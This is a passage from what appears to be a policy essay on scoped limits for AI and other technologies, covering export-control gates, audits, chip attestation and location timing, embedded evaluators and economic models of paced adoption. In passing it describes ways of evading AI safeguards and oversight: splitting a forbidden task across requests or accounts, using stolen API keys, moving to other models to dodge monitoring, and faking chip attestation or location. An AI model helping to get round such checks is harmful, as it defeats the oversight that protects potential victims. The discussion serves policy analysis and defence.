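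Better software may eventually recognize every work zone, since the signs and cones are visible, but it may never tell from a request alone whether the purpose is defensive. Defenders ask models to fix flaws in code every day, as Anthropic pointed out after the June directive, but an attacker could type the same words. To distinguish them, a gate needs outside information, such as proof that the customer owns the code. Without it, the provider has to block some defenders or help some attackers.

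### Do limits grow until someone can check them?

These cases suggest that a limit tends to expand to the nearest boundary that someone can check. California's freeway order seems to be an example, because the hazard was closed lanes but the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from whole freeways.

The proposition can't explain why Waymo also left freeways in other states, because a car can easily check which state it is in. A better explanation is that a fault in the software could appear in Arizona as easily as in California.

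The June directive fits more closely. It barred foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut out everyone because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans at short notice. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that, according to Amazon's cloud unit, Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Blocking foreign regions would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreigners inside the United States.

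When the government let a short list of organizations use Mythos 5 again, the narrower limit was also one that someone could check. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption included the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, so Anthropic didn't need to know each user's nationality.

Other limits, by contrast, cover less than the hazard. Companies find it hard to check whether a chatbot user is a child, and California's SB 243 requires break reminders only for users known to be minors, so it misses children the company hasn't identified. When drone pilots couldn't tell where the FAA's moving no-fly zones were, the agency dropped the blanket ban after three months. It could have closed whole cities to drones instead, but that would have grounded many harmless flights.

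A limit is likely to expand when the people enforcing it would rather block too much than miss a case, as after a sudden failure. It is likely to shrink when blocking too much would be costly or unpopular. Better checks can reduce both problems, but they take time to build, so emergency limits will often be too wide at first.

### False locations, borrowed names and divided tasks

A gate can also check a condition correctly and still admit someone it should refuse, because the information it receives is false or incomplete.

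Limits on place weaken when a service gets a user's location wrong. Online services usually estimate location from the user's internet connection, which can appear to come from another country.

Stolen credentials weaken limits on who may use a system. The security company Rapid7 (2026) describes a criminal market that includes stolen AI accounts and hijacked API keys, which let software send requests to a model. A thief with a valid key can pass the provider's access check.

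In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A reseller can put many customers behind one account, so a provider that has verified the account holder still doesn't know who is using the model. Martin's report gives no figures for how many attackers used resold access.

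Dividing a task weakens limits on actions and scale. Someone can break a forbidden project into requests that each look harmless, or spread the requests over several accounts. Each gate then applies its rule correctly, but only to a small part of the project, much as each of Larkspur's two gates counted only its own robots. A provider can look for patterns across its accounts, but it can't see what the same person asks a rival's model.

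### Italy's ChatGPT block

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, citing privacy concerns. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns. The sudden block let researchers measure how people in one country react to losing an AI tool.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the public activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after. They found no significant overall change in the Italians' output, although the Italians resolved fewer "issues", such as reported bugs.

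Programmers with newer accounts, whom the study treated as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and then the effect shrank. One possible reason for the increase is that they had been wasting time on ChatGPT's wrong answers. The increase on the main measure of output is no longer significant after a correction for testing many outcomes, but the improvement in quality, measured by how many of their proposed changes project owners accepted, remains significant.

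The first version of the research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had a more dramatic headline result, a 50% fall in Italian output. That figure came from one measure, the likelihood of releasing a new software version, and applied only to users who listed a company or other organization, during the first two working days. The 2024 version used more data and replaced it.

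A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week. The studies' findings differ even in the direction of the effect, and none of them can show what a year-long block would do.

The studies agree more closely on circumvention. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with other EU countries to estimate how the block changed searches about VPNs, which can make a connection appear to come from another country. On the first working day of the block, these searches rose in Italy by 52.2 points on Google's relative scale. The average rise over the week was 20.6 points. They also found that the number of people using Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9.4%. *Beyond Code* found that VPN searches fell back to their old level when the block ended.

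These figures show that people looked for a way around the block, but not how many got back into ChatGPT. Many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, so the block may have held better in offices than at home. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, remained available, so some programmers did not need to get around the block.

The block still seems to have served its purpose, since OpenAI addressed the regulator's concerns within a month. A limit that some people can evade may be enough to pressure a company, but it would be a poor way to keep a dangerous ability from a few determined people, who have the most reason to try to evade it.

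### Models on other people's machines

A user can get around limits on an open-weight model without a VPN or a stolen key. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If she runs the model on her own computer, her requests never reach the developer's server, so the developer can't screen them or stop her by closing her account. It can't take the model back either. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests before publishing it, but she can undo that with further training.

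Limits that one provider sets lose much of their value as open models improve. Lawfare described an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that open models could soon have hacking abilities similar to Mythos's, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

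A provider may not see this displacement in its own records. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. A fall in recorded misuse could therefore mean that attackers have either given up or moved to other models.

Governments and companies still have some control over open models through the businesses that users rely on. The largest models need expensive hardware, which many users rent. A cloud company can verify those customers and cut off those who break its terms. App stores and payment companies can refuse to deal with services built for a banned purpose. None of this affects someone who owns enough hardware, but it can stop people who depend on a ready-made service. Rapid7 found that many criminal AI services are short-lived or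 deceptive, so their customers may already have trouble finding one that works.

The law can also punish users for what they do, whichever model they use. And potential victims can secure their own systems. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. A company that fixes a known flaw is protected from attacks on that flaw, whether the attacker uses an open model, a resold model or no AI at all.

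### Penalties and liability

Somebody can switch off or neglect any technical gate, so the penalty for doing so should fall on that person or company. Waymo controls the software in all its cars and can lose its permit if the cars break the limit. No regulator required DJI's lockouts, so the company had little to lose legally by removing them.

Fear of a penalty can make a limit hold even when its legal basis is uncertain. Violating export controls can be a crime, and Anthropic complied with the Commerce Department's directive the day it was issued. The directive treated access to a model as an export, which Mayer Brown called novel. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department explicit power over remote access, which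 suggests that it may not have had that power in June. One Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The directive also gave Anthropic's customers a reason to check who was using its models. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of people using AI tools. Employers can check this more easily than Anthropic because they have personnel records.

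Liability for damages can encourage precautions that no regulator has thought to require. Suppose a criminal steals a company's API key and uses it to attack a hospital. If a company that was careless with its key has to pay for some of the damage, it has a reason to store its keys securely and report a theft at once. If only the thief is liable and nobody can find him, the hospital bears the cost.

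Fines deter little when violations are hard to detect. If a delivery robot company expects San Francisco to notice one violation in 50, the city's maximum fine of $1,000 a day averages $20 for each day the company breaks the rule.

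## How can an outsider check that a limit was kept?

A city that detects only one violation in 50 can raise its fines or try to detect more violations. The second is difficult because most of the records belong to the company it is restricting.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether Larkspur kept to its limit of ten robots out at once. She has to establish three claims:

- Larkspur installed the limit in its gate.
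- The gate checked every trip by the robots connected to it.
- Larkspur ran no other robots.

She can confirm the installation in an afternoon by reading the gate's settings. She can then compare the gate's log with the robots' own trip records to confirm that it checked every trip. But neither source would reveal an eleventh robot that has never been connected to the gate. She could rule that out only by knowing about every robot Larkspur owns, including any it hasn't told her about.

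The International Atomic Energy Agency initially relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). The agency later began to weigh a much broader range of information about each country.

### Auditing a sample

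An auditor rarely needs to read every record. Suppose an AI company handled 100,000 sessions last month and 1% of them broke a rule. An auditor who reads 300 sessions chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The total number of sessions hardly affects this chance, so 300 would also be enough for 100 million sessions with the same violation rate.

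This works only if the violations are still in the records. If the company deletes 900 of the 1,000 offending sessions before the audit, the auditor's chance of finding one falls to about 26%. If it deletes all 1,000, she would find nothing even if she read every remaining session. If the company picks the 300 sessions itself, it can hide the violations without deleting any.

The auditor should therefore draw the sample herself, from a list the company can't quietly change. The company can make such a list by giving each record a time stamp, a digital signature and a fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint, so if someone deletes or edits a record, the fingerprints after it no longer match. The company could recalculate them all, so it must also send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, say every hour. The outsider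 can then detect changes to any record more than an hour old.

A tamper-evident log doesn't show sessions the company never recorded, so the auditor needs evidence from another source to catch them. For cloud companies, Avellar and Grunewald propose calculating each customer's computing use from the number of chips, their speed, how busy they were and for how long. The auditor can compare the total with the hours the company billed, or estimate the total from power use.

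Suppose a data center reports that its 1,000 chips were busy for 12 hours, and each draws a kilowatt when busy. They should have used 12,000 kilowatt-hours. If the electricity meter shows 20,000, the other 8,000 could have powered eight hours of unreported work. Cooling and idle machines could also account for the difference, so an auditor needs to know how much electricity the data center uses on a normal day, and she will still miss small amounts of hidden work.

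Road cameras could also provide an independent check on driverless car companies' logs. If a state camera records an empty Waymo car on a California freeway this week, a company log that shows no freeway trips for the week must be wrong or incomplete. Remote ID provides a similar independent record of drones, but only of those that broadcast.

The best cross-checks use records the operator doesn't control. An electricity company's meter is better evidence than the operator's own billing system, although customers can confirm their bills. But a customer that spreads its work over several cloud companies might look like a small user to each of them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

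### What a chip can attest

An auditor also needs to know that the software writing the log is the software she inspected. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about its location or the software it is running, can help.

Nvidia, whose GPUs are the most widely used chips for advanced AI, describes how attestation works in its Fleet Intelligence service:

1. A program on the server asks the GPU for measurements of its configuration, including its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.
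2. The GPU signs the measurements, using certificates on the chip that lead back to Nvidia.
3. The program sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The checks run daily or on demand. The chip holds its own signing key, but an outsider who relies on the result also has to trust Nvidia, which vouches for that key, supplies the expected values and runs the service that compares them.

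A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody had altered its firmware when the check ran, but it doesn't show what the chip was computing. A GPU with approved firmware would produce the same measurements whether it was looking for a new antibiotic or a new toxin.

Hardware could also sign fingerprints of the AI model and of the gate that screens its requests. The signatures would be good evidence that the operator had installed a limit, but they would identify the programs, not why somebody was using them.

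Attestation also depends on the signing keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's main processor and its memory, and recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. With these keys, they could make an unprotected server look protected.

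TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, and chipmakers generally don't promise protection against attackers who have it. That is reasonable when the server's owner wants the protection, but an owner being checked by an outsider has both the best access to the hardware and a reason to cheat. The researchers took their keys from the main processor, not from a GPU, so the attack doesn't by itself defeat Nvidia's firmware check.

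### Finding a chip by timing its replies

*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, points out that Nvidia's firmware attestation does not show where a chip is. Location matters because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restriction by sending chips through other countries.

GPS is a poor way to check where a chip is. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that someone can fake a GPS signal for as little as $200, and that GPS may not work inside a data center. It recommends timing how long a chip takes to answer a message, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal can travel faster than light.

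Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in glass fiber. Suppose a company registers a chip at a data center in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. If the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the signal covered at most 400 kilometers over the round trip, so the chip is within 200 kilometers of the server. The nearest part of China is more than 1,900 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds.

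A fast reply can show that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometers away, a range that includes southern China, or it could be in Johor on a congested network.

IAPS puts the accuracy of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This accuracy is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data center from its neighbor.

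An owner can cheat by slowing replies, or by speeding them up with private fiber lines that avoid congestion. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) notes that an attacker who combines both tricks can fake a location to within a few tens of kilometers of a chosen spot. These tricks work against systems that estimate distance from typical internet speeds. A rule based on the speed of light is harder to beat. Even if the signal traveled by radio, which is about 50% faster than light in fiber, the Johor chip would have to be within 300 kilometers. But if the owner extracted the chip's key, a computer in Johor could answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

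Timing locates the chip, not the person using it. An engineer in Shanghai could rent the Johor chip over the internet, and its replies to Singapore would still take two milliseconds. A checker would need the rental company's customer records to identify her, and even those might not name her if she rented the chip through a shell company.

### Where chip tracking stands

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. The act was not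 yet law on December 4.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the department a year to require a mechanism, and both timing and on-site audits would qualify. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so an owner might have time to hide a problem before inspectors arrive. The criticism is fair, but the department could still choose unannounced visits.

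The chip industry's trade group, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Nvidia's actions have since weakened the industry's objection. It made Fleet Intelligence optional at first, but on November 30 it said it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, the tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records feed Commerce Department audits. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that location is estimated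 from how long the software takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia hadn't given a start date or said what would happen to companies that refused. The tool's attestation works only on the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is less than a quarter of the estimated number of smuggled chips. Smugglers have no reason to enroll their chips, so the tool can support a claim about where the enrolled chips are, but not about the rest. A central registry of every chip sold would help, because investigators could then notice when a registered chip stopped responding and ask whether it was broken, in a warehouse or smuggled to Shenzhen.

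### Looking at the machines

The investigator can also inspect the site, but what they see there can be faked too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors alleged that the men had sent servers to China and replaced them with dummies, with the right labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to count. One man allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the visit. Inspectors would have done better to switch on some of the machines and request an attestation from the chips inside.

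Another idea in the same paper is to choose chips at random by serial number and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, where staff would check and return them. If the owner had sold 1% of its chips to a smuggler, a request for 300 would probably reveal the sale. The owner couldn't rig the sample because the serial numbers would come from the government's registry. Checking 300 chips at once would be a lot of work for an embassy, but the requests could be spread over months.

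Tavenner reports that CSET examined five categories of methods, including video inspections and GPS. Only physical inspections and timing met its standards for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. The simulations depend on the researchers' assumptions about smugglers, but the result supports using timing to find suspicious chips and reserving inspectors for those.

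### Inspectors inside AI companies

An inspector inside a company can ask about systems that don't appear in any record. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

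OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. These terms look somewhat weaker than METR's at Anthropic, because assessors may miss a problem outside the agreed scope and a delay can make a warning less useful.

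The comparison with bank examiners makes the oversight of both companies sound stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for the government and have legal power to demand records, while these evaluators have access because the companies invited them.

METR had already tried a smaller version of this arrangement. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the text the models wrote while reasoning. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of an Anthropic report, METR saw five passages that the public version leaves out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

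Readers can't judge redacted passages for themselves, but METR can tell them whether the redactions mattered. In its report on the pilot, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement is a useful safeguard that takes little effort, and every embedded evaluator should offer one. METR also says in its list of assessments that it takes no payment for the work, though companies have given it free access to their models.

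Six people can't watch everything a large AI company does, but they can check that a limit is installed, sample the logs and test whether the gate blocks what it should. Their main advantage over a remote auditor is that they may hear from an engineer about a model running somewhere it shouldn't be. That matters most for models a company uses only in-house, because outsiders have few other ways to see them.

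### Checking limits between countries

Countries that agree to limit AI would need to check on each other without a shared police force. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sets out six layers of checks, some on the chip, some elsewhere in the data center and some that rely on people. The checks include signed certificates of the work each chip did, taps on network cables, power sensors and protection for whistleblowers. An inspector might also rerun part of the recorded work on a trusted machine to see whether the results match.

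*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts from what a treaty might require, including locating AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and confirming that a model's test results are authentic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement among the countries that make the most advanced chips. These countries would keep an audited registry of chips and could require features such as location checks and limits on how many chips can be networked together.

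| Proposal | Limit installed | Gate ran every time | Nothing ran outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Yes, through signed certificates | Yes at declared sites, through reruns and sensors | Partly, through whistleblowers |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Partly, through authentic test results | Yes for large training runs on known chips | Partly, by locating chips |
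| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Yes, for limits built into chips | Partly, if owners can't remove the limits | Partly, for chips in the registry |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Not directly | Partly, through audits of computing use | Partly, through chip returns and location checks |

None of these methods can fully show that nothing ran outside the limit. A registry that records chips starting at the factory comes closest, because it doesn't depend on owners declaring what they have. But it would miss chips sold before it began and chips from any country that stayed out of the agreement.

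Most of these checks also suit limits on training better than limits on use. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, and that much power use is hard to hide. But suppose a treaty banned live face recognition at political rallies. A government could break the ban with one server and a few cameras, and counting the country's chips would not reveal it. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing. For limits like these, witnesses and leaked documents are probably better evidence than chip counts.

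### What checking reveals

Every check gives somebody sensitive information. Session logs contain users' private conversations, cloud records name a company's customers, and a foreign spy could use a registry of advanced chips to locate them. Rerunning another country's work might require copying its most valuable model onto an inspector's machine. A government is unlikely to allow that for military systems, which are often the ones its rivals most want to check.

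Attestation can also take control away from a device's owner. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, objects to an experimental Google system that lets companies block people whose phones run independent versions of Android. Many of those people chose these versions to avoid being tracked. The objection is strong for phones, whose owners have done nothing to invite inspection, but weaker for a data center full of export-controlled chips, whose owner accepted conditions when buying them.

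Good design can make these checks less intrusive. IAPS argues that timing wouldn't allow invasive monitoring, because it lets an owner prove roughly where a chip is without revealing anything about its work. Checking session logs can be almost as private. Each hour, the company can send the auditor only fingerprints of the logs, which reveal nothing readable, and later open the 300 sessions she picks. In a month with 100,000 sessions, the other 99,700 would stay private.

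## What do economic models say about limiting a technology by sector or speed?

A regulator that could check compliance with every limit would still have to decide which industries may use a new technology first and how quickly the others may follow. Economists have built several models of this choice, and they differ most in how society learns whether the technology is dangerous.

### A disaster that may never come

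In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors that all use an old technology and can each switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using the new technology does damage year after year, some much more than others. Sectors then want to switch back, but some can't. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

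Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it could arrive in any year, so each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. In the paper's main example, society initially believes there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. If none has occurred after 20 years, that estimate falls to 8.4%, and after 40 years to 3.3%.

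A sector that switches early gains output sooner but may get stuck with a harmful technology. The best plan is therefore gradual, starting with the sectors that would do the least damage. A sector should switch once its potential damage is below a threshold, L:

L = α + (ρ − gN) × [(α − e^−q) / (μλη) − e^−q / (ρ − gO)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the slower-growth example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
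| ρ | Discount rate, the yearly rate at which future output counts for less | 4% |
| gN | Yearly growth in the new technology's quality | 2.6% |
| gO | Yearly growth in the old technology's quality | 2% |
| q | Quality gap, the logarithm of new quality divided by old | 0 at first, rising by 0.006 a year |
| μ | Current belief that a disaster is coming | 20% at first |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if it is coming | 5% |
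| η | Chance that a sector using the technology can't switch back | 50% |

The term e^−q is the old technology's quality as a share of the new one's, so α − e^−q is the extra output a sector gets this year by switching. The product μλη is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes and the sector gets stuck. Dividing the extra output by this chance gives the largest loss from getting stuck at which switching is still worthwhile. The last term subtracts the old technology's future output, which a stuck sector also loses. Multiplying the remainder by ρ − gN converts it from a lump sum to a yearly amount of damage.

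In the example, yearly damage is spread evenly across sectors, from one to five times a sector's output. By year 30, μ is 5.3%, μλη is 0.00132 and e^−q is 0.835. The bracket is about 124.7 − 41.8, or 82.9. Multiplying it by 0.014 and adding 1 gives a threshold of 2.16 times output. The 29% of sectors with damage below that threshold should have switched by then.

| | Slower growth (2.6%) | Faster growth (3.8%) |
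|---|---|---|
| First sector switches | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Adoption at year 20 | 3% | 5% |
| Adoption at year 30 | 29% | 14% |
| Adoption at year 40 | 78% | 30% |
| Last sector switches | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) used the same numbers in a working paper with the same title, so these results did not change in the published version.

The result in the first row depends heavily on the assumption that society can learn about a technology's risks without using it. With slower growth, no sector uses the technology for 18 years, yet the probability society assigns to a disaster falls by more than half in that time. Acemoglu and Lensman justify this by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible when a few people already use the technology, but much less so when nobody does.

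### Why faster growth can mean more delay

For about the first 22 years in the model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted sooner than one that improves more slowly. After that, the order reverses, because the model assumes that damage grows with the technology's quality.

Suppose a stuck sector does $1 million of damage this year, and the damage grows at the same rate as the technology. At a 4% discount rate, the present value of all its damage is about $71 million if the technology grows 2.6% a year, but $500 million if it grows 3.8% a year. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so waiting a few years gives up a smaller share of them.

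This result depends heavily on the discount rate. Future damage is worth so much because the faster growth rate, 3.8%, is just below the 4% discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, with everything else the same, the formula gives adoption at year 30 of 58% with slower growth and 89% with faster growth, and the faster-growing technology stays ahead until every sector has switched. A government should not slow down a technology for improving quickly based on a result that a change of one percentage point in the discount rate can reverse.

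The result also disappears if damage doesn't grow with quality. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman show that in that case faster growth always means faster adoption. They argue that the feared dangers of AI mostly do grow with its abilities. This seems right for cyberattacks, since a better model can break into more systems, but it is less obvious for harms such as students learning less because they use chatbots.

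### Letting safer sectors go first

Without intervention, companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they consider only the damage they would bear themselves. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. An example with two invented sectors can illustrate this, using the slower growth rate and measuring damage in multiples of yearly output.

| Sector | Damage companies bear | Damage to society | Companies would switch | Best date for society |
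|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 1.2 | 4.5 | Year 21 | Year 41 |
| Accounting | 1.8 | 2.0 | Year 27 | Year 29 |

A tax on using the technology would delay adoption in both sectors. But under a uniform tax, the companies that bear less damage will always switch first, so social media will never switch after accounting. A tax heavy enough to delay social media until year 41 would delay accounting at least as long. A separate tax for each sector could get both dates right, but the regulator would need to know how much damage each sector's companies ignore.

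Acemoglu and Lensman call their alternative a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with low potential damage choose freely when to switch, while the rest must wait until a set date. If the regulator let accounting choose and barred social media from switching until year 41, social media would switch on time and accounting would switch only two years early.

They prove that some policy of this kind beats having no regulation, as long as companies bear less than the full damage. Without the policy, the first restricted company would switch when its gain equals the damage it expects to bear. The expected damage to society is greater, so making the company wait slightly longer must help. This shows that a short delay is better than none, but it doesn't show the same for a long delay. For example, barring accounting until year 41 as well would forgo 12 years of worthwhile use.

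The term "regulatory sandbox" is confusing here because it usually means supervised testing. The EU's AI Act, for example, describes a "controlled environment" for developing and testing AI systems. Acemoglu and Lensman's version requires no tests. A fixed end date works in their model because the passage of time itself provides the evidence. In practice, a restriction with a fixed end date can expire without anyone learning anything, as California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras did.

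*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator who first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it in a sandbox, in the usual sense of the word. The regulator then uses the test results to allow a public release or withdraw the algorithm. Taxes fall short in this model too, but here the reason is that developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes.

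### If society learns only by using the technology

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harm can be discovered only when people use the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose a technology would bring $1 billion of benefits in each of two periods if everyone used it, but there is a 35% chance that it would also do $3 billion of damage in each period. On average it would lose $50 million per period, so nobody should use it if society could learn nothing about the risk.

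Now suppose full use would reveal any harm by the end of the first period, and society could then stop. There is a 65% chance that the technology is harmless and brings another $1 billion in the second period. If money in the second period counts for 90% as much as money in the first, that chance is worth $585 million. Subtracting the expected loss of $50 million in the first period leaves $535 million. Waiting would be worth nothing, because society would learn nothing by waiting.

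If a laboratory could detect the harm just as surely without anyone using the technology, society could avoid the first period's expected loss, and waiting would be worth the full $585 million.

| | Use can be reversed | Use can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Society learns only through use | Full use at once | 46% of full use at first |
| A laboratory can find any harm | Wait | Wait |

The upper right cell is the most relevant to scoped restrictions. If society can't reverse its use of the technology, full use loses $95 million on average, but limiting use to 46% at first gains about $88 million. At that level, any harm has a reasonable chance of appearing while more than half of the potential use can still be prevented. Optimists who put the chance of harm at 30% should favor full use if society can't learn about the harm, but should start at 59% if society learns through irreversible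 use.

When use is reversible, full use in this example is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 49%. This figure follows from the payoffs in Gans's proof. The formula printed in the January 2024 manuscript gives 90% because it contains a sign error.

Gans (2024) drew a practical lesson from this in the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, calling for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That is good advice when small experiments can reveal the harm and people can undo it. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is a good example, since the problem became clear within days of release and OpenAI could restore the old version. The advice doesn't suit releasing a model's weights for anyone to download, because nobody can take them back. Public use also isn't always necessary for learning, since Anthropic knew about Mythos's hacking abilities before it gave the model to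 outsiders.

Gans's argument for speed is also weaker for harms that appear only after the first period ends.

### A speed limit for a regulator who knows less

In both models, the government knows as much as the companies do. But an AI developer usually knows more about its own system than any regulator does, and has reasons to keep some of that information private.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a company that learns privately as it develops a technology and wants to take it further than the regulator would. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, or how quickly, so it looks for the rule that leaves society best off in the worst case.

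One proposal is to charge the company a fixed fee and set a hard quota on its activity. Up to the quota, the company pays nothing extra for doing more. If it finds a problem serious enough to make it stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The quota limits the company when it is just optimistic enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would stop. If the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the quota as its beliefs change.

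A tax that rises steadily with the amount of development can fail badly here, leaving no upper limit on society's potential loss. In the worst case, the company learns nothing for a while. The absence of bad news then keeps it barely willing to continue, and it may go on until the harm is enormous.

Koh and Sanguanmoo showed in 2026 that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, as Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In their model, the company learns only by developing the technology. In Gan's newer model, the company learns both by expanding the technology and by waiting. The regulator caps how much the technology can grow in each period and charges nothing for growth below the cap.

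The first theorem is that no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the company might learn and however willing it is to gamble. The second is that, among rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would have no reason to abandon it later.

Suppose the cap lets an AI service double its users each quarter. If the company discovers a serious fault, it may choose to grow more slowly. The company is more willing to gamble than society is, so any risk it finds too large is too large for society as well. If the company learns nothing, it will probably grow as fast as the cap allows. The regulator should therefore choose a pace that it could accept even if the company never slowed down. If the company does slow down, society is better off than it would have been at the full pace.

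The theorems assume that the technology is either beneficial or harmful, that a larger scale makes a beneficial technology better and a harmful one worse, and that the scale can't shrink. They also assume that the company ranks outcomes as society does but is more willing to take risks. This last assumption is reasonable for a startup that could make billions and would bear little of the damage, but less so for a hospital afraid of lawsuits, which might be more cautious than society would like.

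The theorems also don't determine whether the number of users should double each quarter or each year. The regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger to choose the rate.

### How the assumptions hold up

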